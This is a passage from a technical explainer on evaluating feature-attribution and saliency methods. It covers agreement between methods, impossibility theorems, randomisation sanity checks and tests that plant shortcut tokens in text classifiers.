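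| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short sentiment | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights did better than the ones the simple classifier learned itself, and the adversarial weights did much worse on three of the four datasets, so trained attention is not arbitrary. But weights do well on this test if they pick out words useful for predicting the label, and a doctor's list of symptoms might do well too. The test doesn't establish that the original model relied on those words.

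Wiegreffe and Pinter also report a result that weakens their own case. On film reviews, they could train an adversarial model whose attention differed widely from the original's, while its predictions differed by only 0.014 on average and its F1 score was just as high. They say this should make anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation from attention cautious. But the two are different models, so they may well have different explanations.

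If attention is one explanation among several, a low correlation with gradients shouldn't refute it. Wiegreffe and Pinter don't draw that conclusion, and Jain and Wallace can fairly reply that gradients and leave-one-out, which work very differently, still agreed with each other more than with attention. That reply doesn't work for DistilBERT, where the reference methods agree with each other no more than they agree with attention.

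### When agreement is evidence

Agreement is evidence of correctness when the methods target the same quantity and their errors are independent. Suppose two methods use the same definition of importance, and each reports whether "great" or "nap" mattered more to the sentiment classifier. Each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 49% of cases and both are wrong in 9%. They therefore agree in 58% of cases, and they are right in 84% of those (0.49/0.58).

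Now suppose that in some share of cases a common flaw makes the second method repeat the first one's answer, right or wrong.

| Cases in which the second method repeats the first | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 84% |
| Half | 79% | 75% |
| All | 100% | 70% |

As the errors become more correlated, the methods agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are correct. In the bottom row, a second method adds no evidence. We can't tell from a high correlation coefficient whether the methods are accurate or share the same flaw.

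The calculation also depends on the methods beating chance. If each were right only 40% of the time, with independent errors, the answers they agreed on would be right just 31% of the time. Jukić and colleagues admit that using agreement to evaluate methods assumes most of them are close to the truth, and that they can't verify this.

Saliency methods can share errors for many reasons. For example, they may use the same baseline, pass gradients back through the same layers, or feed the model the same kind of altered text. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both tend to give high scores to punctuation, so their agreement on a full stop may come from the methods rather than the model. For images, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that gradient-based methods naturally emphasise edges, and that an edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all, often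 produces very similar maps. People notice edges too, so these maps look right whether or not they reflect the model.

In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) argue for comparing methods and treat agreement between methods as stronger evidence than any one method gives, though not as proof. Their interface shows TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME side by side for a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, along with rules extracted from the trees. Users judge the agreement by eye.

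Three matching panels in this interface shouldn't count as three independent pieces of evidence. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values, the first from the structure of the trees and the second by sampling. If they define a missing feature in the same way, a match is good evidence that the sampling worked, but no evidence that Shapley values answer the user's question. Under the assumptions of the example above, three independent methods that agree would be right 93% of the time. If one of them duplicates another, the figure returns to 84%.

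The extracted rules are a more useful check because they come from the forest itself rather than from another scoring formula. However, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues point out that a feature can appear in many rules that apply to few cases, so a high rule count doesn't imply a large effect.

Agreement can also be useful when methods target different quantities. If occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all rank "nap" first, the engineer doesn't have to choose a definition of importance before acting. Schwarzschild and colleagues similarly argue that when methods agree, the choice between them matters less to the people who depend on the result. That holds only if each method computes its own quantity properly, which agreement can't establish.

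### From diagnostic tests to human intuition

In 2021, Neely and colleagues advised practitioners to stop using agreement to evaluate saliency methods and to use diagnostic tests instead, such as those of Atanasova and colleagues. They kept a smaller role for agreement, as a way to see how the methods' theoretical properties affect their behavior in practice.

In their 2022 version, Neely and colleagues instead suggest trying various methods and having people check whether the explanations fit human intuition for the task, possibly in combination with diagnostic tests. Fit with intuition measures plausibility. A reviewer who sees "eastwood" at the top of one map and "masterpiece" at the top of another will probably prefer the second, even if the classifier has learned to rely on the actor's name. In that case, the reviewer would reject the faithful map, and the engineer would miss the fault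 they were looking for.

Once a diagnostic test has given some reason to trust a map, a person still has to judge whether the model's reliance on "eastwood" is acceptable. The earlier advice is better for choosing between methods.

### What correct scores can leave open

Even if every method agrees and every score is correct, users may not be able to answer their question from the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are complete (the scores sum to $f(x) - f(b)$) and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. When a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, linearity means that each feature's score depends only on its own function.

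For such a model, the two properties together determine every score:

$$f(x) = \sum_i f_i(x_i) \quad\Rightarrow\quad s_i = f_i(x_i) - f_i(b_i)$$

All complete and linear methods with the same baseline $b$ agree perfectly. Suppose that "great" adds 0.4 to the output compared with a padding token, so its score is 0.4. A user wants to know what would happen if the reviewer had written "good" instead. The output would rise in a model where "good" adds 0.5 and fall in one where it adds 0.1. The score of "great" is 0.4 in both models, because the formula uses only the actual word and the baseline, so the user cannot tell the models apart from the scores.

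The general theorem concerns someone who uses the scores to test a hypothesis about the model's behaviour near the input, for example that raising an applicant's income would raise the chance of a loan. Two numbers describe how good the test is: its sensitivity (how often it detects the behaviour when it is there) and its specificity (how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent). Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in the worst case over models,

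$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin toss reaches 1 without looking at the model.

The proof requires a class of models rich enough to behave one way near the input and quite differently further away, which includes moderately large neural networks. It also requires a baseline that isn't confined to the neighbourhood of the input. Because this is a worst-case result, SHAP scores may still be informative about some models, but inferring local behaviour from the scores requires further assumptions about the model.

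The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. For small enough changes to the input, the gradient shows whether raising a feature raises the output. Over larger changes it can mislead, for example where the function has flattened out.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen for that task. In the example above, this means replacing "great" with "good" and looking at the output. Each replacement takes one extra run and needs no saliency method.

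Two recent papers misdescribe the theorem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write in *The Attribution Impossibility* that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but Integrated Gradients has both properties. Sarpong and Commey write that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which makes disagreement unavoidable. But the theorem isn't about disagreement. Its conclusion holds even when all the methods in the group give identical scores, so if anything it is a reason to be cautious about agreement.

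The theorem relies on complicated models, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one score per feature can't represent even some very simple functions that have a single group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for scores assigned to groups of features, which suggests that some conflicts over individual words would disappear if the methods scored phrases.

### Training a model so that methods agree

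Schwarzschild and colleagues treat disagreement as something to train away. They add a term to the training objective that rewards agreement between the gradient method and Integrated Gradients. In effect, training minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\big(\mu\,\rho + (1-\mu)\,r\big)$$

where $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual classification loss, $\rho$ and $r$ are the Spearman and Pearson correlations between the two methods' scores, and $\lambda$ sets how much agreement counts. They tested it on small neural networks for three tables of data with six or seven features each.

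Agreement rose on new data, and also between methods outside the objective. On California housing data, the share of feature pairs that both methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96% for the two methods in the objective, and from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME. On electricity data, agreement rose while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

Training for agreement could have made the scores meaningless, so Schwarzschild and colleagues tested for this by adding random features with no predictive value. LIME ranked at least one of these among its top five features for 11.8% of the electricity examples after normal training and 9.1% after consensus training. Random rankings would do so more than 98% of the time. This suggests that LIME still usually ranks irrelevant features low after consensus training, but it doesn't test whether the methods rank the useful features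 correctly.

Consensus training also made the networks closer to linear. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, seemed to do the same but barely raised agreement, so Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that linearity alone isn't enough to raise it. But weight decay may not have made the networks more linear. They measured linearity by the absolute error of a linear fit to the model's outputs, and weight decay tends to shrink those outputs, which lowers the error even if the function stays just as curved.

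After consensus training, high agreement is no longer evidence that the methods are faithful, because training would have produced it whether or not they were. Schwarzschild and colleagues concede that consensus doesn't by itself make a model more interpretable. Consensus training is mainly useful as a design choice, because users have fewer arbitrary decisions to make when different definitions of importance give nearly the same ranking. Like tying, it can't resolve a disagreement between methods about an existing classifier.

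### Averaging conflicting explanations

Averaging combines the maps without changing the model. It works well against random error, such as the variation among ten LIME runs with different seeds. It doesn't remove an error that all the maps share, and the average is hard to interpret when the methods measure different things.

In the three-word example, occlusion gives (0, 0, 0.4) and Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.4). The average is (0.25, 0.25, 0.4), which ranks the third word first. These averages sum to 0.9 rather than the full output of 1.4, and they don't give the drop in output from deleting each word. If the user averages ranks instead of scores, all three words tie. Nothing about the model gives a reason to prefer one kind of average over the other. Averaging raw scores also assumes that scores from different methods are directly comparable, which nearly all of the data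 scientists interviewed by Krishna and colleagues disputed.

Caraker and colleagues average over models instead of methods. They study how retraining a model with another random seed changes SHAP rankings when two features are strongly correlated, such as income and debt-to-income ratio. Each retrained model may rely on either feature, so the ranking of the pair can flip in up to half of them. They found this instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

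One proof shows that no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, here meaning free of ties. If two equally good models rank the features in opposite orders, a ranking that stays the same must contradict one of them or declare a tie. The proposed remedy is to average the SHAP scores of at least 25 retrained models, which cuts the flip rate to below 1% for features that really differ and reports a tie for interchangeable ones.

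The average describes the data and the training procedure, which may be what a bank that retrains its model every month wants. It is unsuitable for resolving a disagreement about one saved model. If that model relies on income and ignores the debt ratio, an average that ranks the two equally describes the model incorrectly.

### Agreement alongside other tests

Jukić and colleagues defend a modest role for agreement. They argue that every way of checking faithfulness has drawbacks, so the checks should be considered together. Removing words produces text unlike the training data, and planting trigger words establishes the correct importance of only those few tokens. Agreement covers every token and requires neither altered inputs nor retraining. They call it far from ideal but say it adds credibility when other tests support the same conclusion.

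It is reasonable to treat agreement between saliency methods as evidence that they are correct if the methods are different enough for their errors to be independent. Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP are similar, so their agreement adds little evidence. Agreement between a gradient method and one that reruns the model on altered text adds more. Even then, agreement can't make up for a failed diagnostic test, because two methods can fail for the same reason.

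Disagreement is most useful between methods that are meant to compute the same quantity with the same settings, because it then proves that at least one result is wrong. A direct calculation can sometimes show which one. The nap sentence has seven tokens, so computing its exact Shapley values for a fixed baseline requires only 128 runs of the classifier. An engineer who doubts an approximation of these values can check it against the exact ones in seconds, without needing a second approximation.

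## Testing whether a saliency map depends on the trained model

Randomisation tests replace a model's learned weights with random numbers and check whether the saliency map changes, as it should if it reflects what the model learned. They need neither a second saliency method nor a known correct ranking, so they also work on inputs too long for an exact calculation.

Adebayo and colleagues introduced the two standard versions of this test because researchers often chose saliency methods by how good the maps looked. Appearance is a poor guide because an edge detector can produce maps that look just as convincing.

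### Randomising the weights or the labels

Weight randomisation compares a trained model with a damaged copy of itself:

1. Compute the saliency map of an input for the trained model.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random values.
3. Compute the map of the same input again and measure how similar it is to the original.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.

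Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomisation. They also randomised each layer separately, keeping the others intact, to find out which layers a map depends on.

Label randomisation requires a second training run:

1. Shuffle the labels of the training data so that they have no relation to the inputs.
2. Train a new model of the same architecture on the shuffled data until its training accuracy exceeds 95%. It can only get there by memorising the examples, and on new data it does no better than guessing.
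3. Compute maps of the same test inputs for both models and compare them.

If a saliency map of a CT scan is the same whether the model was trained on correct or randomly assigned diagnoses, the map can't explain how the scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

Both tests use rank correlation, as evaluation by agreement does, but they compare one method's scores for two different models, and a low correlation is the good result. Adebayo and colleagues used Spearman's rho and two measures of visual similarity. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches in two images, and the other measure compares the directions of edges.

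They tested the methods on Inception v3, a large image classifier, and on smaller networks that recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or items of clothing. The methods included Guided Backpropagation and GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation works like the gradient method, but sets negative values to zero when passing the gradient back through each ReLU. GradCAM makes a coarse map from the gradient at the last convolutional layer of an image network.

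| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | map changes substantially |
| GradCAM | map changes | map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided Backpropagation | no change | map changes, but still highlights most of the digit |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | order by absolute size stays similar, signed order does not | signs change, but the digit stays visible |

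Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient method and GradCAM pass and that Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM fail. Guided GradCAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and GradCAM maps.

A small network shows how a saliency map can display an image's edges regardless of the weights. The network slides one 3-by-3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU to each result and sums the outputs. The gradient at a pixel depends on the filter and on which of the nine ReLUs it feeds into are active. In a uniform area, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same at every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient, which makes the edge visible even with a random filter.

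### Absolute and signed scores

In the last row of the table, the result depends on whether the tester correlates absolute or signed scores. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also remarks on this conflict, noting that for some methods, certain metrics separated the trained model from the random one although the maps looked very similar.

The cause is the multiplication by the input. Suppose a picture has ten pixels, of which three have the value 1 and seven are black, with the value 0. Gradient times input gives every black pixel a score of 0, whatever the gradient is. Now suppose two models have random, unrelated gradients, and we rank the pixels by absolute score for each model.

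The ten pixels make 45 pairs. In 21 of them both pixels are black, and these pairs tie in both rankings. Another 21 pairs consist of a bright and a black pixel, and the bright one ranks higher in both. The last three pairs contain two bright pixels, whose order is random, so on average they add nothing. Tau-b leaves out the 21 tied pairs, and its expected value is

$$\tau_b = \frac{21 + 0}{45 - 21} = \frac{21}{24} = 0.875$$

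Even if the two models ranked the three bright pixels in opposite orders, tau-b would still be 18/24, or 0.75. A tester could easily conclude from this that the method's maps don't depend on the model, although the gradients in the example have nothing in common.

With signed scores, each bright pixel is equally likely to rank above or below the black ones, so the expected tau-b is 0. The value for a single picture has a standard deviation of about 0.55, so only an average over many pictures is informative.

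Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, objected in 2018 that the test should use signed scores. Binder, Weber and colleagues recount in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that the method passes with signed scores but fails with absolute values. The objection is sound if readers of the map see the signs. But if the software shows only how strongly each pixel or word counts, comparing absolute values is closer to what readers see, and they could well mistake a map of the random model for a real explanation.

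### Randomisation tests on text

Padding in text can cause the same problem as the black pixels. Programs often pad short sentences to a fixed length with filler tokens, and Integrated Gradients with a padding baseline gives each filler position a score of 0. For a 20-token sentence padded to 128 positions, two models with unrelated gradients would have an expected absolute tau-b of 0.92. Dropping the padding before computing the correlation fixes this.

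The test's result can also depend on how the software combines a token's gradient-times-embedding products into one score. With random gradients, their sum, the dot product, is as likely to be negative as positive. Their L2 norm is never negative, and for an embedding of 768 numbers of similar size, it stays within a few percent of a value proportional to the embedding's length. If the gradients were about equally large for every token, the L2 norm would rank the tokens in nearly the same order for two unrelated models, from the longest embedding to the shortest, unless the tester also randomised the embeddings. Real gradients differ in size between tokens, which weakens the effect. But the L2 version of gradient times input did much better than the dot-product version in Atanasova and colleagues' diagnostic tests, so it is worth checking whether its map resembles a ranking by embedding length.

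Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues applied cascading randomisation to Inception and to a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film-review sentences (*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, 2021). They computed Integrated Gradients with and without the factor $(x_i - b_i)$, which makes the scores depend directly on the input.

On images, the version without the factor had an SSIM almost half that of the version with it. On text, both versions changed so much that their median cosine similarity to the original map was near zero. Kokhlikyan and colleagues explain that embeddings lack the visual structure of images and that summing the scores within a token lets positive and negative values cancel.

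The paper concludes that saliency maps are more sensitive to random weights on text than on images. Part of that difference may come from the measures, because it used SSIM for image maps and cosine similarity for text maps, and cosine similarity takes signs into account. The Spearman correlations in the appendix have medians near zero for both images and text. Each average also comes from only ten inputs. Still, the experiment is good evidence that Integrated Gradients with summed, signed scores responds to the weights of a transformer.

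### When two models should have similar maps

An MNIST picture contains only one digit, so a correct map for a digit classifier highlights that digit. An untrained network that reacts to bright pixels may produce the same map. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that such a match is not evidence against the saliency method. They suspect a similar problem in ImageNet, the collection of photographs on which Inception was trained, because many of its pictures show a single centred object.

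They call the problem confounding, because the task determines both what the model learns and which images the tester uses. Let $S(x; M)$ be the map of image $x$ for model $M$, with $M_t$ trained on task $t$ and $M'$ untrained. The effect of training on the map is then an average over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

"Confounding" is not quite the right word, because using the same image for both maps already removes the influence that the task has through the choice of images. The formula is still useful because it makes clear that Adebayo and colleagues tested only a few standard tasks. A method might produce similar maps for trained and untrained models on those tasks but different maps on others.

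Yona and Greenfeld built tasks on which a trained model has to look at only part of the picture:

- They deleted the bottom half of half the MNIST digits and trained a model to tell whole digits from cut ones.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one model to name the addition and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy.
- They put two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a model to name only the object from the first of two groups of classes. It reached about 77% accuracy.

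On all three tasks, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient gave visibly different maps for the trained and untrained models. In the espresso picture, for example, each method highlighted only the espresso for the trained model but both halves of the picture for the untrained one.

These results refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model, but they don't show that it is sensitive enough for ordinary photographs, on which Adebayo and colleagues saw no change. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye, on selected examples. Their advice on choosing inputs still applies to text. A one-word review such as "Great!" is useless for a randomisation test, because every method has to highlight that word, whatever the model.

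A saliency map's sensitivity to randomising the model can depend more on the model's architecture than on the saliency method. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested three detectors, which find and name the objects in a picture. They rated each map on six visual criteria, such as whether it still looked like an edge detector's output after randomisation, and gave higher totals for greater sensitivity. On EfficientDet-D0, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and the smoothed versions of both all scored 7. On the older SSD, all four scored 5. The methods differed only on Faster R-CNN, where both versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1 and both versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5.

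Guided Backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLUs for it to modify, so it returned the plain gradient. The same can happen on text, because BERT and DistilBERT use a smoother function (GELU) in place of the ReLU. Good scores for Guided Backpropagation on such models may be scores for the gradient method, and its failure on image networks is a weak reason to reject it for text models.

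### What survives when only the top layers are random

Binder and colleagues noticed that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) do badly in cascading randomisation, but beat the gradient method, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in a test that covers the highlighted regions of an image and measures how far the prediction falls. They looked for flaws in the randomisation test that could explain the gap. Several of them had helped to invent LRP and so had an interest in the answer, but most of their argument consists of proofs that anyone can check.

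Cascading randomisation starts at the output, so for most of the test the lower layers keep their learned weights. Write the model as

$$f(x) = g(\phi(x), \theta_R)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the intact lower layers and $\theta_R$ for the random weights above them. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to some input feature, then neither does $f$, whatever the random weights are. A faithful method has to give that feature a score of zero both before and after, so the two maps must share their unimportant regions. In an experiment with the image classifier VGG-16, Binder and colleagues kept the layers up to the twelfth and randomised the rest. Grass and the surface of a lake stayed unimportant, while the outline of a fish and the features of a face stayed prominent.

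Features that strongly activate the lower layers also tend to stay important. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives two equal-sized groups of inputs, and every input in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. If the first group's total contribution is positive, the second group's exceeds it at most about 3% of the time, according to a theorem in the paper. A map that reflects these contributions will keep highlighting the first group.

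Residual connections, which pass a layer's input on unchanged, preserve even more. In ResNet-34, an image network built around them, the class scores before and after randomising a single layer remained clearly correlated. The function had changed little, so a faithful map should have changed little too. Transformers have residual connections around every layer, so a moderately high correlation between a transformer's saliency maps in the layer-by-layer version of the test is not evidence that the method is bad.

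These arguments explain why a faithful map keeps some of its structure while part of the network is intact, but not why Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same after every layer was randomised, as Adebayo and colleagues reported. Once no learned layer remains, only the architecture and the input can keep two maps alike. Binder and colleagues suggest that randomising from the bottom up might work better, since it removes the strongly activated features first.

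### Noise looks like sensitivity

The comparison of the maps is also flawed, because random noise scores well. Binder and colleagues proved that the expected SSIM between two maps is lowest when they are uncorrelated, which is easy to achieve with random noise. Rank correlation has the same problem. If a method ignored the model and gave each token a random number, its maps from two runs would have an expected rank correlation of zero, which is a perfect result on this test.

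Adding some noise to a method's scores can also improve its result on the randomisation test. Suppose a method's scores before and after randomisation correlate at 0.8. If a second method computes the same scores and adds independent noise with the same variance as the scores, its correlation is 0.4. It looks much more sensitive to the model, although it is only less precise. Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so erratically from one input to the next that they resemble noise, so the gradient method may have looked more sensitive in the original test than it is.

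Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation changes the map. Among methods whose maps change, the size of the change is not a measure of quality.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test instead, with two new versions that they had first presented in *Sanity Checks Revisited*. The smooth version adds random noise to the input $N$ times, computes a map for each noisy copy, and averages the maps before comparing them:

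$$q_{\text{smooth}} = \rho\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i,\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat e_i\right)$$

Here $e_i$ is the map of copy $i$ for the trained model, $\hat e_i$ is its map for the randomised one, and $\rho$ is any similarity measure. Averaging cancels much of the noise in the gradients. Results stabilised at about 50 copies.

As expected, the smooth version made gradient-based methods look less sensitive and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging removes most of the noise, noise accounts for only a small part of the differences that Adebayo and colleagues found. The smooth version suits text poorly because it adds continuous noise to the embeddings.

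The efficient version doesn't compare the two maps position by position. It sorts each map's scores into bins and computes the entropy, which is high when the scores spread evenly over many bins:

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_{b} p_b \log p_b, \qquad q_{\text{efficient}} = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $p_b$ is the share of scores in bin $b$. A trained model's map should have a clear pattern and a fully random model's map should be disorderly, so a faithful method should show a rise in entropy from the trained model to the random one. For example, if nine of ten token scores for the trained model fall into one bin and the tenth into another, the entropy is 0.33. If the scores for the random model spread evenly over five bins, the entropy is 1.61, a rise of about 400%. A method that assigns scores at random has about the same entropy for both models, so it no longer gets a perfect result.

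This version can miss differences between maps because entropy doesn't depend on which token received which score. If the trained model relies on "great" alone and the randomised one relies on "a" alone, the two maps can have identical entropy. The method would then score zero even though it picked out a different word for each model.

Hedström and colleagues applied the efficient version to ten saliency methods on four combinations of network and dataset. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient method and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original finding, and no method was consistently the best. Random scores did worse than under the original test, but in some settings GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked below them.

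They also measured each test's reliability by checking whether its results stayed stable under small disturbances of the input or the model and changed under large ones. Averaged over their 16 settings, the efficient version scored 0.65, the smooth version 0.62 and the original 0.61, where a perfect test would score 1. Both repaired versions improve on the original, but hardly enough to make a ranking of saliency methods trustworthy.

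Every method they tested changed to some degree, so all of them pass if the test requires only some sensitivity to the weights. This contradicts the report that Guided Backpropagation doesn't change at all. Some of the disagreement is about how large a change has to be to pass, and nobody has set a standard threshold. Padmanabhan and colleagues, for instance, write that all their methods pass, but describe Faster R-CNN as failing in the captions of their example maps.

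### A recent failure

The test still reveals real problems. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) proposes several saliency methods that first split a ReLU network into two networks without negative weights. Zimmermann and Loho replaced the weights in the last three layers of VGG-16 with random values and compared the maps before and after. The maps from SplitLRP, their version of LRP, barely changed. The table gives the mean results for SplitLRP and some older methods.

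| Method | Spearman's rho | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP (four settings) | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Gradient | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Gradient times input | 0.08 | 0.62 |

SplitLRP ranked the pixels in practically the same order when the last layers were randomized (Spearman's rho of 1.00). Binder and colleagues' argument would predict some similarity because the earlier layers were still intact, but not a correlation this high. Zimmermann and Loho's more specific explanation is that without negative weights nothing cancels, so the numbers grow enormously from layer to layer and changes in the last layers have almost no influence on the result.

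The same maps look more sensitive than those of Integrated Gradients when measured by SSIM, so someone who had computed only SSIM would have missed the failure. SSIM depends on the scores themselves and can fall when they change, even if their order doesn't.

The correlation of 0.42 for the gradient method probably can't be compared with the 0.10 for Integrated Gradients. Zimmermann and Loho used the default settings of Captum, a software library whose gradient method returns absolute values. The 0.42 is therefore probably a correlation of absolute scores, while the 0.10 is a correlation of signed scores.

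SplitLRP's maps still look reasonable. In one setting, the highest-scoring pixel lay on the object in 87% of test images, compared with 46% for random maps. But the last layers turn the detected shapes into a decision between classes. A map that hardly depends on those layers can't show why the model classified the object as an espresso rather than a baboon, though it may show where the object is.

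### Conclusions from a failure and from a pass

A failure is strong evidence when the tester has ruled out other explanations by randomising every layer, using signed scores if the method produces them, leaving out padding, and choosing inputs with more than one candidate for the most important feature. If the ranking still hardly changes, it comes from the input or the architecture, and an engineer shouldn't use it to find out what the model learned. If only the top layers were randomised, a failure supports the narrower conclusion that the map leaves out what those layers do, as with SplitLRP.

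Passing the test proves much less than failing it. If someone reversed every ranking from a faithful method, the new rankings would be unfaithful but would respond to random weights just as strongly. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on measuring the quality of explanations and found no agreed standard for such evaluations. Two of the earlier reviews it lists put randomisation in a separate category from faithfulness, which makes sense because a faithful explanation must depend on the model, but dependence alone is far from sufficient.

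There is no agreed threshold for tau, but the value expected by chance is a useful reference point. Tau varies so much by chance on short texts that a single sentence provides little evidence. Averaging over several hundred sentences and a few sets of random weights gives a usable figure. If the average is clearly above zero, the tester can correlate the original map with a ranking that uses no model, such as one by embedding length or position in the sentence. A high correlation would suggest that the property used for the ranking explains the similarity.

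The engineer with the nap sentence could run this test in minutes, and it could eliminate a method. If SHAP still ranked both instances of "great" at the top after the engineer randomized every weight in the classifier, its ranking would not be a reason to add sarcastic reviews to the training data. But if SHAP, LIME and the gradient method all passed, the engineer would still not know whether the classifier had relied on "great" or on "nap".

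## Testing methods on models whose important inputs are known

Saliency maps normally have no correct answer to be checked against, but researchers can create one by training a model to rely on a known feature. They plant a feature that determines the label, confirm that the model has learned to use it, and then check how highly each saliency method ranks it. If a method's map misses the planted feature, that is evidence against the method.

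### Building a test

The procedure that Bastings and colleagues use for text classifiers comes down to five steps:

1. Choose a rule that links planted tokens to a label, such as "#1 means positive".
2. Copy some real texts, insert the tokens at random positions and set the label by the rule, regardless of the rest of the text.
3. Train one model on the real and altered texts together, and another of the same architecture on the real texts alone.
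4. Run both models on new texts that all contain planted tokens. The model trained on the mixture should get nearly all of them right, and the other should do no better than guessing.
5. Compute saliency maps for the new texts and record where the planted tokens rank.

The test's validity depends on step 4. The original words carry no information about the labels of the altered texts, so a model that labels nearly all of those texts correctly must be using the planted tokens.

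Suppose a text has 20 tokens and two of them are planted. Let $G$ be the set of planted tokens and $T_r$ the $r$ highest-scored tokens. Two measures describe how well a method did:

$$\text{precision at } k = \frac{|T_k \cap G|}{k}, \qquad \text{rank} = \min\{r : G \subseteq T_r\}$$

Precision at 2 is the fraction of a method's two top-ranked tokens that were planted. It is calculated like top-k overlap, with the planted tokens in place of a second method's choices. The rank is how far down the list someone has to read to find both planted tokens, and the mean rank is its average over all texts.

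| Places of the two planted tokens | Precision at 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 1 and 15 | 0.50 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.00 | 4 |
| Random (expected value) | 0.10 | 14 |

In a random ranking, each of the top two places holds a planted token with probability 2/20, so the expected precision is 0.10. The third row has the worst precision, but a reader of its top five words will see both planted tokens. In the second row, one planted token is ranked so low that a reader would almost certainly miss it.

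### Three kinds of planted shortcut

Bastings and colleagues planted three shortcuts:

- **Single token:** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The two-token shortcuts imitate a real fault in BERT sentiment classifiers trained on IMDb, which largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "7 / 10", although "7" alone means little. To prevent a single token from being enough to identify the shortcut, the researchers also inserted one of the two tokens into some real texts and left the labels unchanged.

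They planted each of the three shortcuts in SST-2, IMDb and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, then trained an LSTM and a BERT model on each of the nine resulting datasets. Every one of these models classified at least 99.7% of the altered test texts correctly, compared with 50% for the models trained on real texts. Accuracy on real texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the three shortcuts.

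The table gives the precision of some of the methods, where $k$ is the number of planted tokens. Random rankings scored 0.10 or less.

| Method | BERT, SST-2, single | BERT, SST-2, ordered | BERT, IMDb, context | LSTM, SST-2, single | LSTM, SST-2, ordered | LSTM, IMDb, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (L2 norm) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
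| Integrated Gradients, zeros | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

No method was best across all models and shortcuts. The L2 norm of the gradient found nearly every planted token on BERT, but on the LSTM it typically found only one token of a two-token shortcut. Gradient times input did far better on the LSTM, with perfect precision on every single-token dataset, but its precision fell to 0.35 on the token-in-context shortcut in IMDb. A perfect result on an easy shortcut is therefore weak evidence that a method will find a harder one, even with the same architecture and reviews.

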